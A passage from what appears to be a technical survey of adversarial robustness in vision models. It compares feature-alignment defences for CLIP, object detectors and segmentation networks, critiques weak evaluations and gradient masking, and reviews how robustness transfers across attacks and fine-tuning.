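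| Added term | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Predictions | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| Features | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| Both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

This is the clearest measurement of what feature alignment does for CLIP. It adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy but does not measurably improve robustness, which is consistent with FARE's results. Matching predictions instead improves robustness but not clean accuracy.

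### Baselines that don't agree

AdvFLYP's lead over earlier methods is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the full AdvFLYP scores 50.2% and Xing and colleagues' version of FARE scores 20.0%. Khodabandeh and colleagues measured 61.0% for FARE with the same architecture, training set and training budget. The two groups may prepare the images differently, since their scores for the original CLIP on clean CIFAR-10 images differ by almost five points, but that is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap between their FARE scores.

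The attack used in training is a more likely cause. Xing and colleagues use two PGD steps, while Khodabandeh and colleagues use ten. At the start of FARE the student equals its target, so the loss on a clean image and its gradient are both zero. The attack therefore needs random noise to start and then several steps to find a damaging direction. TeCoA's label loss has a useful gradient from the first step, so a two-step attack should handicap FARE more than TeCoA.

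TGA-ZSR's robustness is more doubtful. The method aligns maps of which image regions match the class name, using the original CLIP's maps as targets. Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 37.93% under PGD, the best of the earlier methods, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Such a drop is a typical sign of gradient masking. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, report 28.89% under AutoAttack at the same budget for a version fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, and Waseda and colleagues report 10.3% at a budget four times as large. A single network can't be more robust at a larger budget, so the results must depend on details of training or testing that nobody has identified.

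This affects later work, because Zhang and colleagues build SAFT on TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT attacks the image's average similarity to five descriptions of its class instead of its similarity to one fixed prompt. They show that attacks on a single prompt often fail to reduce the similarity to other descriptions of the same class, which supports this choice. SAFT outperforms TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack.

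### Why did some runs collapse?

FARE and LORE train towards CLIP and DINOv2 features without trouble. DeACL did the same on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR teacher. None of these targets comes from a denoising model, so the lack of denoising cannot by itself explain the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw. The runs differ in several other ways:

| Study | Target | Starting weights | Label loss | Budget | Result |
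|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Diffusion model | DINOv3 | Yes | 4/255 | Trains |
| Huang and colleagues | DINOv3, MAE or CLIP | DINOv3 | Yes | 4/255 | Collapses |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | CLIP | Same CLIP | No | 4/255 | Trains |
| Khodabandeh and colleagues | DINOv2 | Same DINOv2 | No | 4/255 and 8/255 | Trains |
| Waseda and colleagues, with labels | CLIP | Same CLIP | Yes | 4/255 | Trains |

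No study has tested the explanations below directly. They are inferences from comparing the set-ups.

The attack budget is the easiest to rule out, because FARE succeeds on ImageNet at the same 4/255, and LORE at twice that.

A conflict with the label loss is more plausible, since FARE and LORE have no such loss. Waseda and colleagues did combine FARE with a loss on ImageNet's class labels, and the model trained normally and became more robust. But their two losses were compatible, because CLIP's text vectors define the classes and its image features were already close to the right text vectors. Huang and colleagues' classifier has a separate output layer, so its losses are not guaranteed to be compatible.

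Starting weights could matter because FARE's student starts as a copy of its target, whereas a student with other starting weights must learn to match the target while training on adversarial inputs. The DINOv3 runs are evidence against this explanation, since those students started from DINOv3 weights and still collapsed when DINOv3 was also the target. The test is imperfect because the projection head between the student and the target starts with random weights, so the loss may have been high even though the student's features were right from the start. Starting near the target is evidently not enough when the projection head is untrained.

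The alignment term also does not cause the failure simply by outweighing the classification loss. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the alignment term can vary by only 0.2. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Failing to classify therefore raises the combined loss far more than ignoring the target does, so the combined loss cannot favour the collapsed network. The optimisation must have gone wrong during training. Training works in FARE, where alignment is the entire loss.

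The targets might also have been prepared differently. Two channels of the ImageNet diffusion model had abnormally large activations, which made its features less useful until Huang and colleagues set those channels to zero. They don't mention doing this for the other models. A dominant channel makes all targets similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and a student that always outputs (10, 0) matches both almost perfectly. Fixed targets usually discourage a student from learning constant features, and a dominant channel would weaken this effect. But it would more likely make the alignment term useless than stop the classifier from learning.

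The remaining explanation is instability early in training. LORE's experiments show that FARE also drops sharply in its first steps, especially at large perturbation budgets, but recovers. A classifier that has to learn a new output layer and a new projection head at the same time may not recover if the target's gradients are large or erratic during that phase. The diffusion target would then succeed because its features change less when the input changes. This is close to Huang and colleagues' explanation, but it would make the problem specific to early training rather than inherent.

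An easy way to check this would be to leave out the alignment term until the adversarial loss starts to fall, or to train the projection head on clean images first. Removing the head and using FARE's distance with a DINOv3 student and target would test the other main difference. Until someone runs these experiments, the collapse is evidence about one training recipe, and LORE's success with DINOv2 is good reason not to generalize the result to all self-supervised features.

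## Object detection and segmentation

An object detector outputs a class and a bounding box for each object in an image. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Both usually start from a backbone, which is an image classifier without its last layer, and add modules that turn its feature maps into boxes or pixel labels. Pooling the features into a single vector, as many classifiers do, would discard the location information these modules need.

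A detector also has two kinds of loss, one for the classes and one for the positions of the boxes, and an attacker can maximise either or both. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) suggests that this makes detectors in some ways easier to attack than classifiers. Segmentation networks are harder to attack, because the attacker has to change the predictions of 100,000 pixels or more at once. Testing with a weak attack therefore overstates their robustness even more than it does for classifiers.

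Both tasks use large images, which makes every attack step expensive, so early studies used very few steps, often in testing as well.

### Average precision and mean IoU

A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly. Intersection over union (IoU) measures their overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10×10 boxes offset horizontally by 3 pixels share 70 of 130 pixels, an IoU of 0.54. If the offset is 5 pixels, they share 50 of 150, an IoU of 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct if its class is right, and the second counts as wrong.

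Average precision (AP) then ranks all the boxes for a class by the detector's confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP, which runs from 0 to 1, is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes.

Suppose a test set contains two cats and the detector outputs three boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first cat and 2/3 at the second, so average precision (AP) is 0.83. If an attack adds a false box with even higher confidence, precision is 1/2 at both cats and AP drops to 0.5, although the detector still finds both cats.

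AP50 is average precision at an intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. COCO-style AP is the mean over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and is much lower for the same detector. The two usual datasets are PASCAL VOC, with 20 object classes, and MS-COCO, with 80.

The simplest measure for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels given the right class. Mean IoU (mIoU) computes the IoU of each class's predicted and true pixels and averages over the classes. The two measures can differ widely on the VOC validation images, where 74% of the pixels are background. A network that labelled every pixel as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74% under any attack, but an mIoU of only 3.5%.

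### Task-oriented adversarial training

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made the first serious attempt to train robust detectors. They found that an attack on either loss damages both the classes and the boxes, since both depend on the same backbone. But the image gradients of the two losses often point in different directions, so an attack on their sum is a compromise. Their method attacks the losses separately:

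1. Start from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Take one gradient step that raises the classification loss and, from the same starting point, another that raises the localisation loss.
3. Train on whichever of the two images has the higher total loss.

The task-oriented method was tested on VOC at a budget of 8/255 with SSD, a detector that predicts all boxes in a single stage. Under an attack on the classification loss, AP50 was 0.015 with ordinary training, 0.183 with adversarial training on the summed loss and 0.291 with the task-oriented method. However, clean AP50 fell sharply, from 0.721 to 0.480.

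The task-oriented detector's advantage over the one trained on the summed loss disappeared under a stronger attack. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked SSD detectors with 20 steps of PGD, with a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget. The task-oriented detector had an AP50 of 0.196, compared with 0.207 for the one trained on the summed loss.

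### Two alignment modules for detectors

Xu and colleagues wanted to recover some of the clean precision that this kind of training loses. They added two alignment terms to adversarial training, with the argument that a smaller feature gap in a middle layer leaves less for later layers to amplify. Knowledge-distilled feature alignment (KDFA) pulls the student's attacked features towards a teacher's features for the clean image. Self-supervised feature alignment (SSFA) pulls them towards the student's own clean features. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the detector's total loss, the student minimises

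$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x') + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x) + \beta\big[1-\cos\big(h(x'),\,h(x)\big)\big] + \gamma\big[1-\cos\big(h(x'),\,h_T(x)\big)\big]$$

where $h$ and $h_T$ are the pooled features of student and teacher. (The published equation prints $h(x)$ as the target in both terms, but the text makes clear that one target comes from the teacher.)

The features come from the last layer of the backbone, after average pooling. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 10 for YOLO-V3, a single-stage detector, and 1 for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, clean and attacked images count equally in the detection loss. The student's clean features have a stop-gradient, as in SimSiam.

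The teacher is a normally trained detector, and the student starts from its weights, so the two targets are identical at first and diverge as the student changes. As in DeACL, the teacher is not robust, but it only processes clean images. SSFA adds almost no computation because the first step of the attack already passes the clean image through the student.

Xu and colleagues measured AP50 at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. Their attacked score is the average over PGD attacks with 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. These are the VOC results after training with three-step attacks:

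| Training | YOLO-V3 clean | YOLO-V3 attacked | Faster R-CNN clean | Faster R-CNN attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.604 | 0.201 | 0.822 | 0.137 |
| Task-oriented | 0.581 | 0.206 | 0.821 | 0.173 |
| With SSFA | 0.653 | 0.223 | 0.824 | 0.190 |
| With KDFA | 0.672 | 0.240 | 0.823 | 0.217 |
| With both | 0.677 | 0.241 | 0.825 | 0.260 |

The teacher's features are the better target in most respects. For YOLO-V3, KDFA alone does nearly as well as both modules together, while for Faster R-CNN, using both modules gives almost the sum of their separate gains.

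On MS-COCO, with YOLO-V3 and one-step training, the two modules raised AP50 under attack from 0.089 to 0.120 and clean AP50 from 0.490 to 0.510. Ordinary training still had the best clean AP50, 0.545.

Self-alignment (SSFA) raised attacked AP50 in five of the six VOC comparisons. The exception was YOLO-V3 with one-step training, where SSFA alone lowered attacked AP50 from 0.201 to 0.189, although clean AP50 rose slightly. The drop is small enough to be noise.

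The doubling for Faster R-CNN, from 0.137 to 0.260, is partly due to a bad baseline. Each cell below gives clean and attacked AP50:

| Attack steps in training | YOLO-V3, adversarial training | YOLO-V3, both modules | Faster R-CNN, adversarial training | Faster R-CNN, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 / 0.201 | 0.745 / 0.217 | 0.834 / 0.074 | 0.834 / 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.665 / 0.217 | 0.712 / 0.241 | 0.824 / 0.236 | 0.832 / 0.286 |
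| 3 | 0.604 / 0.201 | 0.677 / 0.241 | 0.822 / 0.137 | 0.825 / 0.260 |

Plain adversarial training of Faster R-CNN worked much better with two steps than with three, so the fairest comparison is between the best scores under attack, 0.236 and 0.286. For YOLO-V3, the more useful gain is in precision on clean images. One-step training with both modules matches the best score under attack from plain adversarial training, 0.217, with a clean AP50 that is 0.08 higher.

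### Why these gains need a stronger test

With both modules, the reported AP50 under attack is only about a quarter to a third of clean AP50, a gap that Xu and colleagues acknowledge is large. The true values under attack are probably lower, because the reported average includes a one-step attack and no attack ran for more than ten steps. The step size was the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. Xu and colleagues also ran no adaptive attack, such as one that maximises the feature distance.

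Xu and colleagues' attack left the undefended detector with an AP50 of 0.065 on MS-COCO. When Li and colleagues attacked the classification loss of three undefended detectors at half the usual VOC budget (4/255), AP50 fell to between 0.001 and 0.014. The detectors differ, but Xu and colleagues' attack clearly missed many adversarial examples.

The high clean precision of Xu and colleagues' Faster R-CNN is another reason for doubt. It had a clean AP50 of 0.825 after adversarial training with alignment, whereas Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN had 0.804 with ordinary training and 0.585 with adversarial training. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images helps clean precision, but segmentation networks trained on such a mixture had no robustness.

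A defence can appear to work or fail depending only on the attack's step size. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) uses a method similar to feature alignment. It tries to give clean and attacked features the same distribution, and uses a discriminator to distinguish clean images from attacked ones so that the detector can process them differently. The reported AP50 under attack was 0.415. When Li and colleagues tested the released code and model and changed only the step size, AP50 fell to 0.007, below the 0.013 of an undefended detector, because several small steps evaded the discriminator. Xu and colleagues' detectors have no discriminator, so they may not fail in this way.

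### A third alignment term

A year later, *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reran the two modules on newer detectors. The gains over plain adversarial training were much smaller. On VOC, COCO-style AP rose by 0.005 to 0.007 on clean images and by 0.004 to 0.008 under attack. AP50 under attack rose by 0.013 to 0.034. These attacks were even weaker, with one, two or four steps.

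They argue that the two modules conflict because the teacher's features stay fixed while the student's clean features move. The new method, unified decoupled feature alignment (UDFA), adds a third term that keeps the student's clean features near the teacher's. If this term and the SSFA loss are both small, then by the triangle inequality the KDFA loss is also small.

UDFA also replaces the pooled features with whole feature maps from several levels of the detector, which preserves position. It computes the squared distance separately inside and outside the objects' boxes:

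$$\frac{\gamma_{fg}}{N_{fg}}\sum_{\text{inside}}(s-t)^2 + \frac{\gamma_{bg}}{N_{bg}}\sum_{\text{outside}}(s-t)^2$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the two feature values being compared, and $N_{fg}$ and $N_{bg}$ are the numbers of values in each region. Dividing by these numbers keeps a large background from outweighing a small object.

| VOC, COCO-style AP, clean / attacked | GFLV1, ResNet-18 | GFLV2, ResNet-18 | GFLV2, ResNet-34 |
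|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ordinary training) | 0.506 / 0.050 | 0.511 / 0.059 | 0.549 / 0.072 |
| Adversarial training | 0.488 / 0.103 | 0.487 / 0.104 | 0.531 / 0.137 |
| Original two modules | 0.494 / 0.108 | 0.494 / 0.112 | 0.536 / 0.141 |
| With separate foreground and background | 0.504 / 0.109 | 0.508 / 0.118 | 0.549 / 0.150 |
| With the third term as well (UDFA) | 0.515 / 0.110 | 0.522 / 0.124 | 0.561 / 0.148 |

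(GFLV1 and GFLV2 are single-stage detectors.)

Both changes clearly improve clean precision, which ends up higher than the teacher's. They have little effect on attacked precision, though the third term slightly lowers it in the last column. On this evidence, alignment with a clean teacher mainly helps preserve clean precision during mild adversarial training.

### Robust backbones for detectors

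The largest gains in later work come from starting with an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, as Li and colleagues do. Earlier studies took a backbone with ordinary ImageNet training and trained only the detector on attacked images. Li and colleagues train the whole detector adversarially, using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone. Reusing each backward pass, as in the fast version of ARD, keeps the compute close to that of ordinary training.

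| Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, VOC, 8/255 | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.804 | 0.001 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | 0.585 | 0.190 |
| Task-oriented training, ordinary backbone | 0.600 | 0.182 |
| Adversarial training, robust backbone | 0.697 | 0.322 |
| Task-oriented training, robust backbone | 0.700 | 0.308 |

The robust backbone adds 0.13 to attacked AP50 and 0.11 to clean AP50, while the choice between the two training losses makes little difference. The attacked results come from a 20-step attack on the classification loss, the most damaging of three attacks on the robust detectors. Training for ten times as long from an ordinary backbone did not make up the difference.

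The backbone's robustness is easy to lose. With the same optimiser and the full learning rate, AP50 under attack was only 0.212. Freezing the backbone gave 0.300, so the backbone has to change, but only slightly.

On MS-COCO, under attacks of size 4/255, robust backbones raised AP50 from 0.186 to 0.255 for Faster R-CNN and by more for two detectors of other types. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer and more robust network of similar size, raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 to 0.324. The three detectors were about equally robust with the same backbone, although their other modules differ greatly. This supports Xu and colleagues' choice to align features at the backbone's last layer.

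### Imitating a robust classifier

Feature alignment could help a detector keep the robustness of its backbone. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tried this after finding that a robust backbone alone helps very little if the detector is then trained on clean images. AP50 under attack was only 0.004. Retraining at most one of the backbone's four blocks and updating its normalisation statistics on the new data raised AP50 under attack to about 0.20, without using attacks in training.

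The full method adds an imitation loss and a late phase of single-step adversarial training. With $f^l$ for the detector's features after block $l$ and $f_0^l$ for those of a frozen copy of the robust classifier, the imitation loss is

$$\sum_l \big\| f^l(x) - f_0^l(x) \big\|_p$$

In the adversarial phase, both networks receive the attacked image. On VOC with RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, the full method reached an AP50 of 0.648 on clean images and 0.252 on attacked images.

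Awais and colleagues varied the weight on imitation from 0.1 to 1 but did not report a run with the weight at zero, so it is unclear whether imitation contributed anything. Without adversarial training, the runs with imitation had an AP50 under attack of 0.093 to 0.099, about half that of the basic method without imitation. But the runs with imitation may have retrained more of the backbone, so imitation may not have caused the lower scores.

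Li and colleagues' method is simpler than FROD, has no imitation loss, and gives better results. Both studies trained a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC. FROD's full method reached 0.250 under a ten-step attack, while Li and colleagues' method reached 0.322 under a 20-step attack.

None of these later studies re-tested Xu and colleagues' detectors or UDFA under a stronger attack, so it is still unclear whether feature alignment makes detectors more robust. A good test would be to add KDFA to Li and colleagues' recipe, with the robust backbone as the teacher, and compare the result with the recipe alone. A gain over that recipe would be more convincing than a gain over a detector that starts from an ordinary backbone.

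Recent work on detectors has taken other approaches. *LipSSD* (2026), for example, constrains the detector's Lipschitz constant instead of aligning its features. One reason it gives for looking beyond adversarial training is that such training usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and detection loss, so it may not transfer to other attacks or architectures.

### Why segmentation needs its own attacks

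*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why ordinary PGD works badly on segmentation. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size $1-p_y$. A correctly classified pixel with $p_y = 0.6$ contributes 0.4, while a misclassified one with $p_y = 0.01$ contributes 0.99. Pixels that the attack has already flipped therefore dominate the gradient.

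The segmentation ensemble attack (SEA) runs three attacks of 300 steps each and keeps the worst result. The first leaves misclassified pixels out of the loss. The second does the same but gives more weight to rare classes, which lowers mIoU. The third replaces the cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose gradient fades as the prediction for a pixel gets worse. Each attack starts with twice the allowed perturbation budget and then shrinks the perturbation to fit. SEA has no gradient-free component, so it could still miss gradient masking.

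Under SEA, a network trained with DDC-AT, an earlier defence with apparently robust results, had a pixel accuracy of 0.2% at a budget of only 2/255. Croce and colleagues then trained their own networks at 4/255, starting from either an ordinary or a robust ImageNet backbone:

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Passes over the data | Clean mIoU | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
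| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

With two attack steps and a short schedule, the network becomes robust only if it starts from a robust backbone. With five steps, an ordinary backbone matches it after six times as much training. Starting from a robust backbone therefore mostly saves computation for segmentation on VOC, whereas longer training could not close the gap for Li and colleagues' detectors. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the robust backbone raised mIoU at 4/255 from 12.8% to 17.2% with equal training.

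### Half-clean training and small objects

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) combined ten attacks and re-tested 22 networks that were supposed to be robust. Networks trained on half clean and half attacked images classified almost no pixels correctly under attack at 8/255. Training only on attacked images gave some robustness but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. For one VOC network, it cut clean mIoU from 68.9% to 24.3%, and mIoU under attack was only 5.4%.

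Xu and colleagues trained segmentation networks with the same equal mixture, an ordinary backbone, and at most three attack steps. The resulting networks had high clean scores and no robustness. Detectors may behave differently, but this is a strong reason to re-test the alignment results.

Croce and colleagues' networks were the most robust, though not on small objects. The usual mIoU pools the pixels of all images before computing each class's IoU, so large objects dominate. By this measure, their smaller network's score fell from 72.1% to 32.8% under the ten attacks. When Halmosi and colleagues computed IoU for each image before averaging and left out the background, the same network's score fell from 42.3% to 7.3%. In their examples, the attacks removed small birds entirely from the predicted segmentation but left part of a large one. Li and colleagues' robust detectors have the same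 weakness. With a ResNet-50 backbone, their COCO-style AP under attack was 0.053 to 0.064 for small objects and 0.222 to 0.267 for large ones.

Feature alignment might help here if it gave small objects more weight, as UDFA's separate foreground term does to some extent, but nobody has tested this under strong attacks. Pretrained features alone do not make a network robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that attacks cut the VOC mIoU of networks with self-supervised backbones by roughly three quarters or more, whether or not the backbone was frozen.

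Newer work on robust segmentation mostly improves the attack used in training. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first attack the pixels the network is least confident about, then spread the perturbation to those it is more confident about. They report that training with this attack produces more robust networks than training with earlier ones. The benchmark study *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) concludes that segmentation methods still fall significantly short of being reliable under attack.

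## Whether the gains carry over to new attacks, datasets and fine-tuned models

Most results so far come from testing networks against the same attack used in training, on images from the same dataset. In practice, an attacker can use a different attack, a camera can add noise absent from the training images, and developers routinely fine-tune networks for new tasks. A network may stay robust under one of these changes but not another, so each needs to be tested separately.

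### Attacks that training did not cover

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 robust models on unfamiliar attacks. It tested CIFAR-10 models trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on six of these attacks. Two limit the norm of the perturbation, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Among the other four, ReColor shifts colours, StAdv moves pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA limit how far the image moves in a neural network's feature space.

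| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Two other norm attacks | Four remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) | 82.3% | 49.4% | 45.1% | 20.2% |
| Variation regularisation | 72.9% | 48.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% |

Robustness carries over fairly well between norms and budgets. Across the models, robustness to the training attack explains more than 70% of the variation in robustness to the other norm attacks. Diffusion features fit this pattern, since they improved ℓ2 robustness even though training used only ℓ∞ attacks.

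On CIFAR-10, robustness to the training attack explains almost none of a model's robustness to LPA and StAdv. These attacks can make changes far outside the training budget. If StAdv moves a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel, the pixel values along the edge change by 255, about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit.

ACL, which aligns attacked views without labels, scores almost the same as plain adversarial training here. Variation regularisation, a 2022 method by Sihui Dai and colleagues, is a form of feature alignment because it penalises the largest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same image. It gains 5.7 points on the four attacks that don't limit a norm but loses 10.5 points of clean accuracy.

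A small gain in robustness to the training attack should usually bring an even smaller gain against unfamiliar attacks. The strongest model in *OODRobustBench* is 27.4 points more robust to the training attack than a weak ResNet-18, and 11.0 points more robust on average to the six unfamiliar attacks. At that rate, a method that gains one point against the training attack would gain about 0.4 against the unfamiliar ones.

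Hypersphere embedding, which scales the features and the last layer's weights to length one, is an exception. It is about as robust as TRADES to the training attack (53.8% against 52.6%), but averages 46.2% on the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 26.5% for TRADES. The benchmark runs the same attacks on every model, so gradient masking could explain part of this advantage. An adaptive attack would show whether it does.

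Training on several attacks at once also involves trade-offs. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation must reduce robustness to another. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also found that training on elastic distortions can reduce robustness to other attacks.

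The benchmark does not include patch attacks, which change a small region of the image by any amount. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 values and can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.7, more than 17 times the usual budget. There is little reason to expect training on changes within that budget to protect against such a patch.

### Keeping robust features while learning a new task

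Developers often take a network trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a smaller one. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a robust network stays robust when fine-tuned only on clean images.

In the first experiment, retraining the last block of layers in robust CIFAR classifiers on clean images from the same dataset left robustness intact, but robustness dropped suddenly as more blocks were retrained. The robustness therefore seemed to come mainly from the features rather than the classification layer.

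The safest way to transfer these features is to freeze them and train only a new last layer. This leaves the network little room to learn the new task. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let all the weights change but added a loss that keeps the penultimate features near the original ones:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\big\|h(x) - h_0(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $h_0$ is the frozen robust source network and $h$ starts as a copy of it. Robust representation matching later used a similar loss to train new students.

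Shafahi and colleagues trained only the last layer for the first half of the 20,000 steps. The source features for each training image never changed, so the team computed them once and stored them. This made training faster but ruled out random crops and flips, which would have changed the features.

They transferred a WideResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

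| Weight λ on the feature loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Features frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

No run sets the weight to exactly zero, but the first row is close enough to stand in for ordinary fine-tuning, which erases nearly all the robustness. With a weight of 0.005, the network is as robust as one with frozen features and is 7.3 points more accurate on clean images.

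The robustness that carries over to CIFAR-10 is still modest, at well under half of the 45.84% robust accuracy from adversarial training directly on that dataset, which also gave 87.25% clean accuracy. The source network had 22.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a score that is easier to beat on CIFAR-10 because it has only ten classes. The feature loss preserves the robustness that the old features can offer the new task.

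Frozen features from a robust ImageNet network gave a similar result. At a perturbation budget of 5/255, they reached 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.11% for adversarial training. But when Shafahi and colleagues transferred them to small subsets of CIFAR-100 with very few images per class, they beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy.

These results predate AutoAttack, which might lower them, as it did MixACM's.

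### Why ordinary fine-tuning erases robustness

Later work measured robustness throughout fine-tuning, not only at the end. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer in seven ways and, early in training, attacked it at least every few hundred steps. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for several of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10%.

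Their explanation is that the new layers first learn to use the pretrained features, which improves both scores, and that the network then starts to rely on patterns that predict the class but are easy for an attacker to reverse. The fall was steepest on datasets that require fine distinctions, such as one with 200 bird species, and mildest on CIFAR-10, whose classes the network had already learned in pretraining.

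Updating fewer weights doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, updating only the biases scored 0.21, full fine-tuning 0.11 and training only the last layer 0.06. On the bird dataset, inserting small modules around the attention layers scored highest, at 0.15, while full fine-tuning scored 0.09.

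The transformer had no adversarial training, and the attack budget was only 1/255. The experiment therefore shows how a network gains and loses a weak natural resistance to attack, which may differ from how a robust network loses its robustness.

A small mathematical model helps explain why weak patterns are dangerous. Suppose each of $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that averages them is right 99% of the time if

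$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt d}$$

An attacker can reverse every feature's average relation to the label by shifting each one by $2\eta$. The required shift is 0.47 with 100 features, but only 0.047 with 10,000. A network that combines many weak features can be accurate but very fragile.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also argue that full fine-tuning lowers the threshold to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$. This step is wrong because full fine-tuning in their model doubles every weight, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The experiments are better evidence than the theory.

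Adversarial fine-tuning can also move a model too far from its starting point. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that CLIP's weights drifted further during adversarial fine-tuning than during ordinary fine-tuning. This supports keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original, as FARE does with its features.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of language models before and after fine-tuning. Eight became less robust and two more robust. The eight all used the BERT architecture and the other two used Electra, but two models are too few to say with confidence that the architecture made the difference.

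### Do self-supervised models keep their advantage?

Self-supervised models might transfer better because they don't learn their features for one set of classes. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares seven of them with a supervised network. All eight are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without adversarial training.

The table gives scores on clean and attacked images, with frozen backbones. The classification scores average over many attacks, some fitted to each image and others applying the same perturbation to every image. Segmentation is tested on VOC and detection on a dataset of people.

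| Pretraining | ImageNet | Other classification datasets | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 78.7 → 36.6 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 79.9 → 37.7 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
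| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

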